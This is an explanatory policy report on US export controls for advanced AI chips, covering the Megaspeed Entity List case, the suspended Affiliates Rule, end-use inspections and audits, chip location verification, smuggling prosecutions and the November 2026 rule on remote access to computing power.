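A suspension trigger specifies the fact that sets it off, the evidence required, who decides, the delay, the scope, and the terms for reinstatement. The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips, shows how important each part is.

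BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026 over suspected diversion of AI chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not have to prove that any chip had reached China.

The decision belonged to the review committee, which the Commerce Department chaired. Ten days before the listing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that Commerce had not acted, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

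The US inquiry into Megaspeed began in 2024, and in May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal no-sell list the following month. BIS added it to the Entity List 17 months later, after a scandal over links between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. During those 17 months, neither Nvidia's refusal nor the Entity List stopped other suppliers from selling to Megaspeed. Senator Pete Ricketts proposed a bill that would have required a decision on the company within 30 days.

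The listing covered Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions. Alibaba called its subsidiary's inclusion erroneous and said it would contest it. There is also a dispute about which chips the listing covers. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, pointed out that BIS had left out the footnote it normally uses to cover foreign-made goods that contain US technology. BIS replied that sending Megaspeed any advanced AI chip is now unlawful, wherever it is made. Goods already in transit had a 30-day grace period, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO*.

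*Reinstatement* requires a unanimous vote of the committee. Its members regularly review whether the grounds for each entry on the list still apply, but the procedure does not commit them to removing a company that takes particular steps. A cloud provider that has cleaned up its customer list therefore has less reason to cooperate than it would under a licence that stated the terms for resuming deliveries.

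### Automatic triggers and the Affiliates Rule

The delay over Megaspeed came from a discretionary trigger, which has no effect until officials decide to use it. An automatic trigger takes effect as soon as its condition is met. For example, a licence generally expires after four years, and a licence obtained by a false statement is void even if BIS has not discovered the lie.

The Affiliates Rule is the most ambitious automatic trigger in the US chip controls. Before it, the Entity List covered a legally distinct subsidiary only if BIS listed it by name. BIS added the Chinese server maker Inspur in 2023 but six of its subsidiaries only in March 2025, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. The rule automatically covers foreign subsidiaries that are at least 50 per cent owned by companies on the list. Their stakes are added together, so holdings of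 30 and 20 per cent by two listed companies are enough, according to the National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* (2026).

BIS doesn't have to open a file on each subsidiary, but exporters have to find out who owns their customers. The ownership test can also miss companies that a listed party controls through board seats or management rights while owning less than half the shares. A buyer that knows the threshold can arrange its ownership to stay below it.

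The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for six weeks. After President Trump met President Xi in South Korea, the US agreed to suspend it for a year (Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025)). In return, China suspended its export restrictions on rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic products. The US had suspended a control rather than withdrawn a licence, so trade that the rule had restricted became easier.

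BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) removed the expanded affiliate controls from the EAR on 10 November 2025 and provided for them to return automatically on 10 November 2026. BIS estimated that the suspension would save exporters only 245 licence applications, though that figure leaves out sales that companies would have dropped without applying.

As the date approached, the two governments extended their trade truce to 10 January 2027. On 5 November 2026, BIS issued a rule that extended the suspension to the same day. BIS gave no substantive reason beyond the need to extend the pause, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). The text of the Affiliates Rule did not change, and the rule will take effect after 10 January unless BIS acts again (Dechert, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal*,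 2026).

A fixed return date has some value, because officials must openly decide to keep a control suspended. But it did not isolate the rule from trade negotiations, and may have given China a convenient date by which to ask for another extension. Discretionary triggers face the same pressure less visibly. Reuters reported in June 2026 that, to avoid tension with Beijing, the administration had held back from listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to Head Topics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*.

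### Facts that can set off a suspension

The usefulness of both automatic and discretionary triggers depends on how soon officials can establish the fact that sets the trigger off and how closely that fact is linked to the harm the trigger is meant to prevent.

- **Diversion** is closest to the harm that the controls are meant to prevent, but the people responsible try to hide it. Officials may need months of records and site visits before they are confident, and the chips can stay in use in the meantime.
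- **A change in ownership or listing** usually leaves a trace in company registers or government lists. It says less about what happens to the chips. The Pentagon's listing of Alibaba told BIS something about the company's links to the Chinese military, but nothing about who was using its servers.
- **A capability finding** is a judgement that a buyer or a product can do something dangerous. In March 2025 the review committee listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence after concluding that it had developed large AI models and advanced chips for military purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis. The H20 letter also rested partly on capability, since the concern was what the chips could contribute to a supercomputer.
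- **An expiry date** needs no evidence at all. The exporter has to apply again, and officials can look at what the buyer has done since the first licence. At the usual four years, though, a licence that BIS granted in spring 2026 would run until 2030, by which time the buyer could have received all its chips. BIS can set a shorter period when it issues the licence.
- **A government that tolerates evasion** can justify action against a whole country. BIS already takes it into account when a host government prevents a check on a buyer before a licence is granted. It does something similar for the five countries that the November 2026 rule singles out, which are Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. This kind of trigger gives a government a reason to enforce the rules, but it also burdens companies that have done nothing wrong.

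### What a suspension reaches

Even a well-founded suspension may stop only part of the continuing harm. The share it stops is its reach. The Thai data-centre operator from the first section had received 600 of its 1,000 H200s when the authority suspended the licence. If the harm is proportional to the number of chips in use, the suspension's reach was 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40 per cent. It would have been 80 per cent if the authority had acted after the first lot of 200, and zero if it had acted after the last lot.

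The reach can grow as equipment wears out. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 per cent of the chips fail each year and the operator can't replace them. After three years about 514 of the 600 would still work. If the operator would otherwise have kept all 1,000 running, the reach would have risen from 40 to about 49 per cent. By then the chips would be getting old, but the operator would have had three years' use of them.

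How quickly this happens depends on what else the suspension covers. Ending a licence for 1,000 chips stops the remaining deliveries under that licence. An Entity List entry goes further, because other suppliers also need a licence to send the company goods, software and technology under US control. Megaspeed, which has been listed, may struggle to maintain and expand its data centres if it can't get replacement equipment, although the listing does not ban every commercial dealing with it (Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*). Denial orders typically go further still and forbid others to service US goods the person already has.

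Even these wider measures have limits. The EAR generally does not cover software that a company publishes for anyone to download, so an operator could keep installing such updates. Repairs need skilled people and spare parts, but an operator can take parts from some machines to keep others running.

The chip plants in China were more exposed. Their machines need a steady supply of parts and maintenance, much of it from American companies or dependent on US technology, which is why BIS expected so many extra licence applications. Refusing those licences could have brought production down fairly quickly. A data centre full of working chips needs much less from its suppliers, so refusing licences would affect it less.

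BIS often does not use its full powers. When it added companies to the Entity List in October 2025, it let goods already in transit complete their journey by 7 November (PRIA's *US Adds 29 Risky Entities to Export Blacklist Shake-Up*), although it can turn licensed shipments back. A grace period protects carriers and sellers that acted in good faith, but a buyer that expects to be listed can rush its orders into transit.

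Loosening a control can also affect chips that are already installed. Under Part 750, licence conditions lapse once the goods no longer need a licence, though BIS can still punish earlier breaches. If BIS removed the licence requirement for the H200, Chinese buyers would no longer be bound by the conditions they had accepted on remote access.

The timing of a suspension matters much less for hosted models, such as those covered by the June 2026 order to Anthropic, than for chips. An authority can make suspension more effective for chips by spreading deliveries over a longer period, say two years, and checking the buyer before each lot.

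## Checking how chips are used after delivery

To suspend a licence over diversion, or to check a buyer before each lot, an authority has to learn where the chips are, who controls them, who uses them and what for. It has to learn this about a data centre that somebody else runs, usually in another country. Suppose the Thai operator keeps its 600 H200s in the building named on the licence. An inspector who counted them would find nothing wrong, even if a new owner had taken over the company and a firm with a parent in Shanghai was renting the capacity to train a model for a military customer.

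Authorities use or are considering six ways to find out, and most of them answer only one or two of these questions.

| Means | What it can show | Cost | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-use inspections | Where the chips are on the day, and sometimes who controls them | Officers' time and travel, and the host government's consent | Long established, with few officers |
| Exporters' reports | Who bought the chips and, if contracts require it, who uses them | Mostly paid by the exporter | Long established, uneven in quality |
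| Customs data | Where declared shipments went and who received them | Analysts' time, since governments already collect the data | Long established, with poor search tools |
| Tips | Any of the four, depending on what the informant knows | Low | In use, with a bill on rewards before Congress |
| Location checks in chips or firmware | Where the chips are, at any time | Probably low per chip once the system exists | Early commercial use, not yet required by law |
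| Workload verification | What the chips have computed | High | Proposals |

### How inspections work

BIS calls its inspections end-use checks. In a pre-licence check, officials establish whether a prospective buyer is genuine, and in a post-shipment verification they inspect the goods after delivery. Analysts use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to choose the cases. An export control officer then visits the buyer and recommends a rating. "Favourable" means the buyer is complying with the licence, and "unfavourable" means there are signs of misuse or diversion. "Unverified" means the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because the buyer refused access or couldn't be found. After an unfavourable or unverified rating, analysts are supposed to put the company on an internal watch list so that officials look harder at its next application.

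The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the fiscal year to September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. It completed about 1,100 in 2022, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). BIS made almost all of the 1,840 checks after the goods had shipped, and only 54 before it granted a licence. It processes about 30,500 licence applications a year, so it visits a buyer in advance for roughly one application in 560.

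Officers posted at US embassies and consulates made about 88 per cent of the checks. Newsday reported that there were only 11 of them worldwide in December 2024. If the number was still about the same in 2025, each officer made nearly 150 checks that year, or about three a week, on goods ranging from machine tools to toxic chemicals. In the early 2000s BIS had officers in Beijing and Dubai and was adding posts in Moscow, New Delhi and Hong Kong. In 2023 it hired one officer each for Finland and Taiwan. With so few officers, a region is unlikely to have more than one or two. The *Export Controls Enforcement Act* (2025), a bill in the House of Representatives, would station more officers abroad.

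Commerce's trade-promotion staff sometimes fill in as inspectors. In a review of firearms exports, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted that the same official could visit a distributor to promote American goods and later have to inspect it. BIS had no guidance on handling this conflict. According to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025), GAO found in June 2025 that BIS had made no long-term workforce plan since 2016, although its workload had grown a lot. GAO also criticised BIS for removing licence conditions without consulting the departments that review applications, so the Defense Department might agree to a sale because of a condition that no longer applies when the inspector arrives.

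### What auditors found

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong between October 2019 and September 2024, or about one for every 14,600 of the 9.35 million exports in that period. The export total seems to include ordinary goods that need no licence, so BIS must have checked a larger share of the sensitive ones.

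The auditors were more worried about what BIS did with the cases it chose. They found 99 of the 642 still open in the case system. In 23 of them, nobody had made the visit. In most of the other 76, an officer had made the visit, but the analyst had not rated the result and sent it to a supervisor. BIS guidance says this should take five to ten days. Half of these cases had been open for more than a year, and eight for more than two. As a result, BIS had not opened a lead for investigators in five cases, and had left Chinese parties with poor results off the watch list in 13.

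BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. Their case system can't send reminders, so supervisors had to look up each file by hand. Findings that nobody has read can't trigger a suspension. BIS accepted both recommendations but objected to the overall finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, arguing that inspections are only one part of enforcement.

The choice of cases is haphazard too. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which covers exports that might reach Russia or Belarus, describes analysts searching millions of shipping records with spreadsheets. One analyst looked at shipments from the past 12 months and another went back five years. Most did not say that they used BIS's guidelines for picking high-risk shipments, and one did not know about them. The inspector general's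 earlier report, *Lack of Defined Processes and Procedures* (2020), criticised the lack of procedures for monitoring checks.

In the Russia and Belarus cases, officers made 676 checks over two years and rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. Over the same period, BIS opened 290 investigations and closed seven. An investigation generally takes four to five years, which is longer than a licence usually lasts. BIS can suspend a licence before an investigation ends, but an authority that waited for proof of a violation would usually act after the last delivery.

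### China's terms for inspections

US inspectors can visit a Chinese data centre only if the Chinese government allows it. China allowed no such visits until June 1998, when its trade ministry and the US Commerce Department made an arrangement that is not legally binding. US inspectors could then visit if the buyer had obtained an end-user certificate from the Chinese authorities. GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) reported that China set the procedure for each visit and, according to Commerce officials, limited the number of visits each year. Hong Kong let US officials inspect whatever they liked without notice.

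In October 2022, BIS set a 60-day limit for completing a check, after which a company could face restrictions if its government was obstructing the check. Two months later, BIS said China had become more receptive. Verifications in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, then fell to 174. Some of the rise was probably due to China lifting its pandemic travel restrictions in early 2023. Still, the 60-day limit gave Beijing a reason to allow checks, because its own companies would otherwise lose supplies.

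Some friendly governments also keep American inspectors out. In the 1990s Britain, France and Germany did the checks themselves and passed the results to Washington.

### The supercomputer inspections of the 1990s

The US has tried inspecting every powerful computer its companies sold to certain countries. In 1996 it let exporters ship many high-performance computers without a licence to civilian buyers in 50 countries that it considered a military or proliferation risk, including China, Russia, India and Israel, and left the exporters to judge whether a buyer was civilian. In 1997 several machines turned up at Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and with a military user in China. Congress responded with a law that required exporters to notify the Commerce Department of planned sales. The law also required Commerce to inspect every machine above a set speed after delivery, whether or not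 the sale had needed a licence.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports the first year's results. Commerce had completed visits to 104 of the 390 computers shipped to the listed countries, including one of the 191 in China. Of the other 190 in China, 105 had arrived before the 1998 arrangement and 82 had no Chinese end-user certificate, so Commerce thought it futile to ask to visit them.

Commerce rated all 104 completed visits favourable. Those results did not include an unfinished check, which found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user.

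Inspectors were supposed to record the serial number and any upgrades, ask who had remote access and for what purpose, and notice whether security seemed too strict for a commercial site. But GAO (1998) reported that US officials agreed these visits confirmed only that the computer was physically there. Scientists from the Energy Department's laboratories said it was easy to conceal how a computer was being used, and that the inspectors had no computer training. An expert could find out by examining the data inside the machine, but this would be costly and intrusive.

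Licences at the time could require buyers to keep logs, accept inspections at short notice or allow remote electronic monitoring. Commerce officials told GAO that they no longer reviewed logs, had never made a short-notice visit and did no remote monitoring. They regarded these checks as the exporter's job.

GAO found much the same a few years later when it reviewed inspections of all kinds of goods. Inspectors had checked about 6 per cent of licences for countries of concern (428 of 7,680) and rated 62 of the checks favourable without anybody seeing the item. Of 25 companies that GAO visited or interviewed, nine said inspectors had not asked about the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of them. GAO did find one check that worked, in which a team of engineers spent a day in 2003 studying a type of chip-making tool, then examined the tools in China and confirmed the buyer was complying.

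Commerce complained that the mandatory visits took people away from investigations, and that the task would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. GAO replied that Commerce could not say when that would happen. The objection is weaker for AI chips, which are expensive and mostly sit in large data centres, so one visit can cover thousands. BIS approved nearly 880,000 H200-class chips for about two dozen Chinese companies, and a small team could plausibly visit all their main sites every year if China allowed it. The team would still face the problem that the Energy Department's scientists described.

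### Verifying what a chip has computed

Proposals for workload verification aim to check how chips are used without having an expert search the customer's files. The chip or its firmware records its work and signs the record with a secret key, so that the operator cannot alter it unnoticed. The operator declares what it ran, such as the training of a particular model. The inspector then repeats a small, randomly chosen part of that work on a trusted machine and compares the result with the record. A match is good evidence that the declaration is true, and the inspector does not need to see most of the data.

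Large training runs do not repeat exactly, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so the inspector must decide how close a match is close enough. Operators and their customers would have to trust the inspector with samples of valuable code and data. A verified record might show that someone had trained a language model of a certain size, but not whether it was for military use. The method is probably better at confirming that chips were not used in a very large training run than at distinguishing civilian from military work.

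It remains a proposal for exported chips. The H200 certifications don't require such a record, and inspectors who can't yet review ordinary files on time would struggle to manage one.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

It is much easier to check where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby:

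greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If a server in Bangkok gets a reply in 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most about 500 kilometres away and cannot be in China. A reply in 40 milliseconds proves little, because a slow network can also delay a reply from a chip in the next building. The chip has to sign its reply with its own key, or another device could answer in its place. The check does not identify who is renting the chip.

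The Chip Security Act would mandate location verification and require chip companies to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Members of Congress introduced the bill in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it by 42 votes to none in March 2026, days after prosecutors brought the largest chip-smuggling case so far.

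The committee's text would give Commerce one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including periodic audits at the buyer's site. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the bill does not force companies to build in location tracking or a remote off switch, and it lets Commerce count existing security practices and waive some of the rules. An off switch would greatly extend the reach of a suspension, since the authority could disable chips already exported, but buyers would have good reason to avoid chips that have one.

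Rehman (2026), a blogger, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the "periodic" audits in the committee text need not be unannounced, so an operator could prepare for them, and thinks a year is too long to wait. The text limits Commerce to techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law, which seems to exclude workload verification. It also requires checking only whether a chip has gone to a destination of concern, so a system that never identified remote customers could satisfy it.

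Companies and their critics disagree about whether location checks are feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review, to which Nvidia did not respond.

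At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the US, companies that mainly rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can locate processors for US government audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The act was not yet law. Nvidia's requirement covers its neocloud customers, and a smuggler's buyer is unlikely to be one of them. But if a chip that should be reporting from Malaysia stops doing so, inspectors have a place to check.

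### Exporters' reports, customs data and tips

Exporters know more about their customers than officials do, but their knowledge often ends at the first sale. In the 1990s the government relied on computer makers to record their end users, and GAO found the records inconsistent. One company sold through resellers to customers it could not name, and another listed "resale" as the purpose of several sales. A third required its resellers by contract to obtain a statement from the final user, so the gap was avoidable. The H200 licences require details of the buyer's know-your-customer (KYC) procedures, and the November 2026 rule puts duties on the data centres themselves. The Chip Security Act would also have Commerce write rules on reporting unapproved movements of chips and changes of end user.

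Customs records cover even shipments by companies that would never report themselves. They show the declared contents, value, destination and recipient, and an unusual rise in chip imports can point officials to a country or a new trading company. They don't show where the goods go after the first recipient unless another customs service shares its own records. Sharing records costs little compared with sending officers, but BIS's analysts would need better tools to use them.

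Data centre staff may know who rents the chips and what they run, which no outside record shows. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which the US Senate passed in May 2026 and sent to the House, would pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information leads to, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. On a penalty like Applied Materials' $252 million, the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million. BIS would have to start an investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Rewards of this size should attract informants but also many worthless claims, which the same small BIS staff would have to sort.

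### Prosecutions and the scale of smuggling

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member of the American server maker Super Micro, and two other men. They allege that the three conspired to illegally export $2.5 billion of servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. The defendants face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. BIS, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. A smaller case from November 2025 concerned chips allegedly sent to China through countries such as Thailand and Malaysia.

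Days after the March indictment, Senator Elizabeth Warren and others urged Commerce to suspend every licence for Nvidia AI chips and servers going to China and Southeast Asia while it reviewed them. The suspension would have restricted every lawful buyer in the region but not unlicensed trade.

BIS's totals show that enforcement increased overall, from 112 indictments in 2024 to 162 in 2025. These totals are weak evidence about chip enforcement, because the convictions that BIS lists for fiscal year 2025 include cases involving guns and drones sent to Mexico and a stolen-vehicle scheme.

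Officials' figures for chip smuggling give the dollar value of known or alleged deals. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who sponsored the rewards bill, cites reports of at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. Those would total more than $800 million, and the Super Micro indictment alone alleges three times as much. Neither figure includes undiscovered deals.

Converting such a figure into a number of chips requires assuming a price per chip and a detection rate. If each AI chip costs $40,000 including its share of the server, $2.5 billion buys about 62,500 chips. If investigators uncover between a tenth and a half of smuggling by value, and this were all they had uncovered, the true total would be between 125,000 and 625,000. The fivefold range comes from the assumed detection rate, which nobody has measured, so these totals are illustrations rather than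 estimates of actual smuggling.

### What a lack of reported violations tells

The same unknown decides how much comfort an authority can take when it hears of no violations. Suppose BIS has licensed 1,000 data-centre operators and believes that 200 of them, or 20 per cent, break their conditions. It inspects 6 per cent of them, the rate that GAO found for 2000 to 2002, and an inspection uncovers half of the violations it could find. BIS then detects 6 of the 200 offenders. It hears nothing bad about the other 194, or about the 800 honest operators. The probability that an operator with a clean record is an offender is

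194 ÷ (194 + 800) = 19.5%

BIS started with an estimate of 20 per cent, so a year without a detected violation has barely changed it. If its methods caught 80 per cent of offenders instead, 40 of 200 would remain undetected, and the probability would fall to 40 ÷ 840, or about 5 per cent. In general, with a prior probability *p* and a detection rate *d*, the probability after no violation is detected is *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*).

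More visits help only if each has a fresh chance of finding the violation. Four visits that each caught half of the remaining offenders would leave about 12 of the 200, and the probability would drop to 1.5 per cent. Repeat visits might work this way for missing chips, which an operator would have to hide again every time, but not for forbidden use, because an inspector who can't see what the chips are computing on the first visit won't see it on the fourth. Clean inspections are therefore fair evidence of where the chips are but poor evidence of how they are used.

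Reported violations can rise even when compliance is not getting worse. In the Russia and Belarus audit, officers made 174 checks in the first year and 502 in the second, and the share they rated unfavourable rose from 1 to 7 per cent. Buyers may have behaved worse, or BIS may have chosen its targets better. Without random inspections, there is no way to tell from these figures which explanation is right.

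## Controls on remote access to computing power

Inspectors struggle to find out who uses a chip, but a company that rents chips out has a contract, a payment record and a login for every customer. The provider can also close an account without anyone recovering a chip. The United States made little use of this advantage until November 2026, because BIS had long held that renting out computing power was not an export.

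### The 2009 opinion and the gap it left

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion, its written answer to a question about how the rules apply, concluding that the EAR did not cover computing capacity supplied over a network. The EAR control goods, software and technology, and the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS reaffirmed this view in 2014, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It treated software in much the same way. An American company could let foreigners use a program on its US server as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

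The opinion did little harm while almost anyone could buy the hardware. After October 2022, it meant that a Chinese company could rent chips it was not allowed to buy. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, calls cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, held talks with at least one European data centre about leasing clusters of 8,000 or more Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. Moonshot mainly wanted to run its models for users, but it also asked about capacity for training.

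The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed on 12 January 2026, would give BIS power over foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back the Senate version, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, but the bill has not become law.

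### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration had already tried a much broader approach with the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies until 15 May to comply (Faegre Drinker, 2025). It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country and used exceptions and quotas to sort countries into three tiers. Close allies could obtain chips fairly freely, while China and other embargoed countries could not obtain them at all.

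Most of the world fell into the middle tier. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aim as keeping these countries at least a generation behind the most advanced models. The rule placed that frontier at 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the level CSIS associates with GPT-4. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, equal to about 50,000 H200s. BIS could as much as double the quota if the country's government committed to protecting the chips, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025).

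A data-centre company could avoid the national quota by becoming a validated end user. In a BIS example, chips licensed to an ordinary company counted against the host country's quota. Once BIS had authorised the company as a national validated end user, it no longer needed individual licences and had its own quota. Companies with the higher "universal" status did not use up national quotas either. BIS thus assessed the company's security once, before the chips were exported, and in return made it simpler for the company to obtain large volumes.

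The rule never got far enough for BIS to test any of this. Industry and partner and allied governments protested, according to Morrison Foerster. In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next 18 months, exporters had only guidance on data centres, which directed them to look closely at sites above 10 megawatts.

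The November 2026 rule removed the country tiers, the data-centre authorisation and the control on model weights. BIS kept the part of the regulations that extends US control to certain advanced chips made abroad with American technology. National Law Review notes that such a chip remains under US control after it is built into a foreign server, so the new restrictions on data centres can cover machines that have never been in the United States.

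### The 12 million TPP threshold

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule and directed its release. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. WilmerHale take the announcement's wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed about issuing the rule. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

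Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, covers exports and re-exports of advanced chips and servers containing them, and transfers of these items within a foreign country. Anyone doing this needs a licence if they know that the items are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau access to more than 12 million TPP in total. BIS reviews applications case by case, and no licence exception applies unless BIS provides one.

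National Law Review puts the H200 at 15,832 TPP. The threshold in H200s is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96

so 758 H200s are enough to exceed it. Newer chips reach it much sooner.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

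The count covers only the computing power available to the restricted companies, however large the data centre is. A site with 20,000 H200s stays under the threshold if it rents 700 of them to Chinese customers, but exceeds it if two Chinese customers rent 400 each.

WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the older one limited shipments and the new one limits access. A Chinese company can still rent 757 H200s from one provider. At 16-bit precision, which is common in training, each chip performs about 990 trillion operations a second at best. If a real training run achieves a third of that, the cluster would need about 15 months to reach 10²⁵ operations, the level CSIS associates with GPT-4, and nearly 13 years to reach 10²⁶. The threshold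 therefore rules out training a leading model with a single provider, but leaves a fair amount of room for smaller models and for running finished ones.

BIS also foresaw that an operator might divide a large cluster among several buildings, so it counts access across "linked data centres". These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole, and a digital link between them is enough. But BIS adds up access by data centre, not by customer, so a Chinese company could apparently rent 700 H200s from each of ten unconnected providers. This would work quite well for answering users' questions, since each cluster can handle its own share, but would be awkward for training one large model, which needs constant communication between chips.

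### What the seller has to know

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. A seller therefore cannot avoid the rule just because nobody told it outright who the data centre's customers were. The new rule also specifies what the seller must collect.

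Suppose an American supplier wants to send 2,000 B300s to an operator in Poland. It must obtain enough information about the operator's KYC checks to show BIS that the operator looks for direct or indirect ownership or control by persons from D:5 countries or Macau. If the operator cannot or will not answer, that is a red flag, and BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt before shipping or apply for a licence.

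This presumption of knowledge, which resembles the one BIS applies to foundries, removes the advantage of not asking. The questions about control also go further than the 50 per cent ownership test in the Affiliates Rule. A company with a Chinese minority shareholder now has to explain who controls it, even if its parent is Japanese and it needs no licence.

Holland & Knight report that the licence requirement also covers indirect access, where a data centre's customer comes from an unrestricted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. Providers therefore have to ask customers how they use the computing power and for whom. Banks ask similar questions about their customers' money, with mixed success.

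Cloud providers share chips among many customers and move work between sites, so one corporate group's access can change from hour to hour. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) warns that resellers can also hide who finally receives the computing power. An operator can reduce these problems by giving restricted customers a fixed pool of chips that stays below the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating capacity in this way.

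### Changes after delivery and existing customers

Section 744.24 continues to apply if a buyer's intentions change, whereas most export conditions describe what the buyer intends to do. If a data centre later starts to supply restricted companies above the threshold, BIS treats the change as a transfer within the country. Whoever makes the change, such as the owner or operator, then needs a licence, even if they had no part in the original purchase. A supplier that ships chips without a licence must warn the recipient of this requirement.

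BIS has in effect created an automatic trigger that ends the right to supply computing power without a licence when restricted customers' access passes 12 million TPP. The operator is the first to know when this happens, but it would also lose the revenue. An operator that keeps quiet may go undiscovered unless BIS or a supplier checks its customers again.

Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale object that the rule does not identify which prohibition these licences would lift. The threat of losing future supplies is clear for an operator that wants to expand, but weak against one that already has all the chips it needs.

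BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that rank products in an online shop or posts on a social network, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. A provider using the exemption must report the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting content, and cannot generate new content. The exemption could be valuable to companies such as ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, whose demand has helped to drive data-centre construction in Southeast Asia. But the same chips can later be used to train a language model, and a provider that sees only how busy they are may have trouble telling the two uses apart.

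### Brazil, Southeast Asia and the Emirates

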